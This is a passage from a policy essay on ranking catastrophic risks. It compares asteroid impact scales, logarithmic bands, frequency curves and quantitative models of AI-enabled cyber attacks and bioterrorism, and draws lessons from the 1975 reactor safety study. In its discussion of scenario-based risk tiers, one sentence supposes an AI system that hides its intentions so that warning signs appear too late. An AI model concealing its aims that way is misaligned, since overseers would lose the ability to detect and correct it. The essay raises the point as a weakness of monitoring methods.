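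For public policy, the most useful approach may be to avoid relying on enormous estimates of what could be lost. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept that one prominent argument from the value of the far future goes too far, because it implies that society should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They conclude that a democratic government can't base its policy on that argument. But they find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to support spending much more than governments do now on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

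Whether the objection applies to AI depends on which estimate one believes. A chance of 0.38% or 3% over a lifetime isn't tiny by everyday standards, since the household in the first example would insure against a fire with a 0.2% chance in any year. A chance of 1 in 30 million, the public's median in the second survey format, is much closer to the odds in the stranger's offer. At that chance, extinction would have to mean the loss of more than a quadrillion lives to match the 44 million expected deaths among present people implied by the superforecasters' figures.

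## Which ways of ranking would do better?

Astronomers use two scales to rate events that are very unlikely but could be very destructive. The Torino scale, introduced in 1999 for the public, gives every object that might hit the Earth a whole number from 0 (virtually no risk) to 10 (certain global catastrophe). Astronomers toned it down in 2005 to avoid needless alarm (Adler, *Impact risk scale revised*, 2005). The Palermo scale, set out in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002), is for specialists.

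Chesley and colleagues thought the Torino scale suited the public but had drawbacks for experts. An impact gets the same rating whether it is 90 days or 90 years away. Whole numbers can hide a large difference between two objects or exaggerate a tiny one. Any impact below one megaton of TNT scores 0, however likely it is.

### The Palermo scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

The Palermo scale compares the chance of a particular impact with the chance of a random one:

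Palermo value = log₁₀(p ÷ (f × T))

Here p is the chance of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and f is the background rate, the average number of impacts a year with at least the same energy. f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the energy in megatons. This estimate rests largely on craters on the Moon. A value of 0 means the impact is as likely as a random one of at least that energy in the years before it. A value of −2 means it is a hundredth as likely, and +1 means it is ten times as likely.

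In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance at 3.1%. If the impact would release about 8 megatons, the calculation is:

- background rate: 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0057 a year
- chance of a random impact before the date: 0.0057 × 7.8 ≈ 0.044
- Palermo value: log₁₀(0.031 ÷ 0.044) ≈ −0.2

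The asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth was therefore about 70% of the chance that some object at least as large would hit over the same eight years. The table applies the formula to three dates in 2025.

| Date | Chance of impact | Torino | Palermo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | just over 1% | 3 | −0.7 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | −0.2 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 | −3.0 |

The chance of impact tripled between the first two dates, but the Torino rating stayed the same. According to New Space Economy, Palermo values between −2 and 0 indicate threats that warrant careful monitoring, and those below −2 indicate threats with no likely consequences. Similarly, Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* records that Apophis, an asteroid discovered in 2004, reached 4 on the Torino scale and 1.10 on the Palermo scale, about 13 times the background risk, before further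 observations lowered both ratings.

Such a rise often comes before an all-clear. Suppose an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 1.27 million km long, and the Earth, 12,700 km wide, lies on it. The chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the line no longer reaches the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

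### What an AI version would lack

An AI version of the Palermo scale would need a background rate, but no AI catastrophe has ever happened, so the observed rate is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Forecasters could supply a rate, but the result would compare one judgement with another. AI also has no equivalent of impact energy, which astronomers can usually estimate within a small factor from an asteroid's brightness and orbit. A few weeks of observations settled whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, but nobody can expect to settle the risk from AI that quickly.

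The Palermo formula would be the wrong tool for ranking AI against asteroids even if AI's background rate were known, because it compares each threat only with the usual danger from threats of its own type. If AI and asteroids were each exactly as dangerous as usual, both would score 0, even if AI killed a thousand times as many people on average.

The same problem arises among asteroids. An asteroid a little over a kilometre wide might release 100,000 megatons of energy on impact. If such an asteroid had a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting the Earth on the same date as 2024 YR4, its Palermo value would be −0.4, lower than 2024 YR4's peak of −0.2. But its expected energy, the probability of impact times the energy released, would be 1 megaton, compared with about 0.25 megatons for 2024 YR4.

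Chesley and colleagues recommend using expected energy to judge the human, economic and environmental threat from an individual impact. Expected energy is the asteroid version of expected loss. Unlike the Palermo value, it has a counterpart for AI, expected deaths.

### Logarithmic bands without a last band

The British register's bands already rise by factors of five, but they stop too early at both ends. With enough extra bands, a larger event would get a higher number, as it does on an earthquake magnitude scale, instead of being grouped with smaller events in a final band.

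Suppose each band covers a factor of ten and is numbered by the power of ten where it starts. Chances from 0.01% to 0.1% are in band −4, because 0.01% is 10^(−4), and death tolls from one billion to ten billion are in band 9. The table compares this scale with the British one, adding the likelihood and severity scores for each. The third row is an invented disaster that only just reaches the worst square on the British grid.

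| Hazard | Chance in five years | Deaths | British total | Tenfold-band total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI (superforecasters) | 0.0244% | 8 billion | 1 + 5 = 6 | −4 + 9 = 5 |
| One-kilometre asteroid | 0.001% | 800 million | 1 + 5 = 6 | −5 + 8 = 3 |
| Disaster in the worst square | 26% | 1,001 | 5 + 5 = 10 | −1 + 3 = 2 |

The expected tolls are about 2 million, 8,000 and 260. The British totals tie the first two and rank the third far above them, while the tenfold bands rank all three correctly.

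They can still be wrong, but only within limits. For example, a total of 5 covers expected tolls from 100,000 to 10 million, so two hazards with the same total can differ by a factor of up to 100. If their totals differ by one, the lower-scoring hazard can have up to ten times the expected toll of the higher-scoring one. If their totals differ by two or more, the order must be right.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) favour bands of this kind in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Where data is scarce or missing, they recommend estimating likelihood and severity to an order of magnitude instead of seeking a precise probability. This suits AI because a forecaster who can't defend an estimate of 0.0244% may be able to defend "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000".

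A severity scale that stops too early groups very different catastrophes together at its top level. In the largest recent survey of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks on a five-point severity scale. Its top level, "catastrophic", starts at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if current practices continue.

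These figures are far above the superforecasters' 0.14% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity in five years, but the thresholds are very different. The two examples that define "catastrophic" are also far apart. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expected an expensive series of cyber attacks and one who expected human extinction would both have chosen the top level.

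Risks with the same average rating can also differ in their chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems and competitive races between developers tied for first place, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competitive races 16.6%. Averaging an ordinal scale like this one also gives too little weight to the worst outcomes.

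### Curves of frequency against death toll

A band still reduces each hazard to one event. A frequency curve shows, for every death toll, the chance of an event at least that deadly. NASA (2026) does something similar for asteroids. Its computer model simulates many possible impacts, estimates how many people the blast, heat and waves would affect in each, and calculates how likely different numbers of affected people are.

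The 2022 tournament gives two points on such a curve for each hazard, one for the death of a tenth of humanity and one for extinction. If we connect the superforecasters' two points with a power law, the curves for AI and nuclear war cross at about 1.5 billion deaths. Nuclear war is more likely to cause disasters smaller than that, at least down to 800 million deaths, and AI is more likely to cause larger ones. An official who chose a single scenario would therefore determine the ranking by choosing how many deaths it involved.

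The area under a frequency curve equals the expected number of deaths. For disasters that kill at least 800 million people, this area is about 70 million deaths for AI and 68 million for nuclear war. AI's clearer lead in the earlier calculation came from assuming that every lesser catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity, so the superforecasters' estimates are better described as a tie.

A frequency curve would also avoid the main fault of the reasonable worst-case scenario, because nobody has to decide which outcomes are too extreme to include. But the curve can't be more reliable than its inputs. The line between the tournament's two points for AI is an assumption, and drawing it as solidly as the line for asteroids would mislead people.

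### Ranking by ranges

A cautious way to handle uncertain inputs is to give each hazard a range and rank one hazard above another only if the first's lowest value exceeds the second's highest. The table uses expected deaths over five years, taken from the tournament. The asteroid's range comes from the two estimates of how often a one-kilometre object hits the Earth.

| Hazard | Lowest | Highest |
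|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.9 million | 20.6 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 2.4 million | 6.8 million |
| Pathogens | 1.0 million | 6.7 million |
| One-kilometre asteroid | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The rule ranks AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens above the asteroid but does not order those three. This partial ranking holds whichever forecasters' estimates are used, and it still holds if the risk from AI rises over time, as the superforecasters expected.

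The result depends on whose estimates go into the range. Including Fodor's very low estimate for AI would make the ranges for AI and the asteroid overlap. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give outlying estimates, because ranges that include everyone's view will usually overlap too much to rank the risks.

The rule can also be too cautious. Both the superforecasters and the experts put AI above nuclear war, but the ranges overlap because the rule compares the superforecasters' low figure for AI with the experts' high figure for nuclear war. Few forecasters would give both figures. It would be fairer to compare the hazards within each forecaster's answers and publish the share of forecasters who put AI first.

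### Modelling AI risk step by step

All these methods need a probability. Analysts can get one by splitting a disaster into steps, estimating each one and combining the results, instead of asking forecasters for a single figure. The most detailed public attempt to do this for AI is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Murray, Quarks and colleagues. Each of its nine models of cyber attacks multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does.

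In their model of ransomware attacks on small firms, for example, about ten criminal groups each make about 200 attempts a year without help from AI, or 2,000 in total. Nine security experts then estimated how AI systems of different abilities would change each factor. Because this took so much expert time, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts' estimates for the other eight risk models. For the ransomware model, the human experts predicted a much larger rise in risk than the language models did, sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

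For catastrophes, a more useful example is Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers one danger, an individual or very small group that makes a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

- how many people there are with different levels of scientific training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- how many would be caught or otherwise fail
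- how many would try in a given year
- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then imagines an AI system that enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The table gives the central estimates before any new safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Baseline | With the AI system |
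|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely than trained biologists to try. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

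A laboratory trial can measure how many more graduates succeed with an AI system's help, and the model turns the result into a yearly chance of an epidemic, a step that company safety frameworks leave out. Over two years, the period the British register uses for attacks, the chance would rise from 0.3% to 2%, and the likelihood score from 2 to 3. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, roughly what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm.

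Multiplying the central estimates gives different results from the headline figures. For example, a 0.15% annual chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, nearly twice the reported 2,000. The reported figures appear to be medians from 100,000 simulations, but ranking by expected loss requires means. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the means are about four times the reported figures, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000.

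The 90% ranges for the two situations overlap, so ranking by ranges couldn't show that the AI system makes things worse. In the model it always does, because the same uncertain inputs, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic, affect both estimates equally. When two estimates share inputs, the ratio between them can be much more certain than either estimate.

The model can't replace an estimate for AI as a whole. Over five years, 14,000 deaths a year comes to 70,000, about a fortieth of the toll that the superforecasters' figures imply for AI. Righetti left out attacks by governments and other biological weapons, and the model doesn't cover loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method behind the cyber models. Its developers hope to extend the method to loss of control, which will be harder because nobody can count past cases or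 test the crucial steps in a laboratory.

### The reactor safety study of 1975

Nuclear engineers faced similar doubts fifty years ago. American regulators had argued that a reactor's physical barriers would contain any accident, but by 1966 experts had recognised that a molten core could break through them. Regulators then needed a number to show that such an accident was improbable. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400).

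Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works back from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose a pipe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking in a year, and the main and backup pumps then each have a 1-in-100 chance of failing. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of all three failures is one in 10 million. But if they share a power supply, the loss of one could mean the loss of both, and the chance could be close to one in 100,000.

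The study's summary compared reactors with other hazards, including meteorites. It gave a chance of about one in a million a year that an accident at one of 100 American reactors would kill at least 1,000 people, roughly the same as the chance that a meteorite would. In 1978, a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

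Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. Its overall numbers were unreliable, but its list of dangers was better than the one regulators had been using. Because the study set out its assumptions, critics could find the faulty ones and correct them. The Commission later adopted a benchmark for serious core damage of less than one case per reactor in 10,000 years of operation.

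AI risk models may be useful in the same way before anyone can trust their totals. Reactors are easier to model, though, because engineers designed their parts and can test them separately. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees about certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, since they train their systems instead of designing each part. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that is.

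### Several catastrophes and one budget

Even perfect estimates for every hazard wouldn't show how much to spend on each. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck proved in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society can't decide whether to prevent several major catastrophes by assessing them one at a time, because preventing any one of them may be worth the cost even if preventing all of them isn't.

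In their model, each catastrophe would cut consumption if it struck, and society can prevent it by giving up a fixed share of consumption for good. Let w be the largest share that society would give up to prevent one catastrophe if it could do nothing about the others, and let c be the share that prevention costs. If an extra pound is worth four times as much when consumption halves, the benefit and cost are:

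- benefit B = 1/(1 − w) − 1
- cost K = 1/(1 − c) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the highest value of:

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Benefits add up, but costs multiply because people are already poorer from earlier sacrifices when they make each new one. If three catastrophes each have w = 20% and c = 18%, then B is 0.25 and K is about 0.22 for each.

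| Catastrophes prevented | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| One | 1.025 |
| Two | 1.009 |
| Three | 0.965 |

Each project passes when tested separately, since 18% is less than 20%. But society does best by preventing only one catastrophe, and preventing all three is worse than doing nothing.

The effect almost disappears when the sums are small. With w = 1% and c = 0.9%, all three are worth preventing. Governments spend far less than that on most catastrophic risks, so for now Martin and Pindyck's result is a weak reason for inaction. It would matter if countries spent on the scale Jones considers for AI, which in one version is more than 8% of GDP.

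Hazards can also affect one another directly. If safeguards stop AI systems from helping terrorists make viruses, they reduce the risk from both AI and pandemics. Separate assessments of the two hazards could count this benefit twice or not at all.

The largest risk isn't necessarily the best place to spend the next pound, just as the household's next £20 was best spent on the pipe. According to Saeri and colleagues, an international standard on risk management advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. On the superforecasters' figures, AI would then get about 360 times as much effort as asteroids. But suppose another billion pounds could either cut the risk from AI by 0.1% or halve the risk from asteroids, by paying for telescopes to find them and a way to deflect them. Over five years, spending it on AI would save about 2,900 expected lives, and spending it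 on asteroids would save about 4,000. These percentages are invented, but the best choice depends on how much the extra money would reduce each risk, which a ranking by size leaves out.

### The case against numbers

The most familiar complaint is false precision. Righetti points out that Bunn (2006) and Mueller (2009) used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. Anyone who had read only one of them would have been far too confident in the answer. Publishing ranges helps, but the ranges in the Reactor Safety Study were too narrow.

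Numbers can also be manipulated, since a company can adjust a few assumptions until it gets the answer it wants. But on a qualitative scale it could simply choose the word "low", and outsiders would then have no individual assumptions to challenge. Murray and colleagues argue for publishing uncertain estimates because experts can then find exactly where they disagree.

Breaking the estimate into steps may also add little. Security experts who know an AI system well might predict the yearly damage better by estimating it directly than by multiplying guesses about attackers, attempts and success rates. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored how well expert judgement works for the most advanced AI. The steps do at least expose mistakes like that of one expert in the ransomware study, whose estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without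 AI, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

The hardest objection to answer is that modelling draws attention to the risks that are easiest to model. Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios, favouring attacks that were already common and removing those they considered unrealistic. That is sensible for a first attempt at modelling cybercrime, but it resembles the British rule that excludes "highly unlikely extremes". The same approach would exclude loss of control if it were applied to AI as a whole. Readers could then see a precise total for the modelled risks and treat the others as zero.

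### A mixed approach

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to sort AI systems into tiers of risk. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), recommends numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible. Where the margins of error are unacceptably wide, assessors should use scenarios, and where scenarios don't work either, they should base the tiers on what a system can do, as most companies do now.

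Cyber attacks suit the numerical approach. Records of past attacks provide a baseline, organisations already report incidents, and AI-assisted attackers will probably breach weaker systems before well-defended ones, which gives some warning. A tier might be defined as a given chance of a given amount of damage. Caputo and colleagues think the severity of loss of control is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Under the scenario method, the top tier would be a harmful scenario that has fully come about, and a system would go in a lower tier if there were signs that part of the scenario was happening.

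Scenario tiers are a reasonable way to run safety rules inside a company, since an engineer can check for signs of a scenario but not for a 0.4% chance of extinction. They work less well for comparing hazards because they have no probabilities, so loss of control would again go unranked beside pandemics and asteroids, as on the British register. The tiers also depend on partial versions of a scenario appearing before the full one, and a system that hid its intentions might give few signs until it was too late.

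Assessors could keep the scenarios and attach a wide range of probabilities to each. Such a range might be useless for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, but it would let assessors compare loss of control with other hazards.
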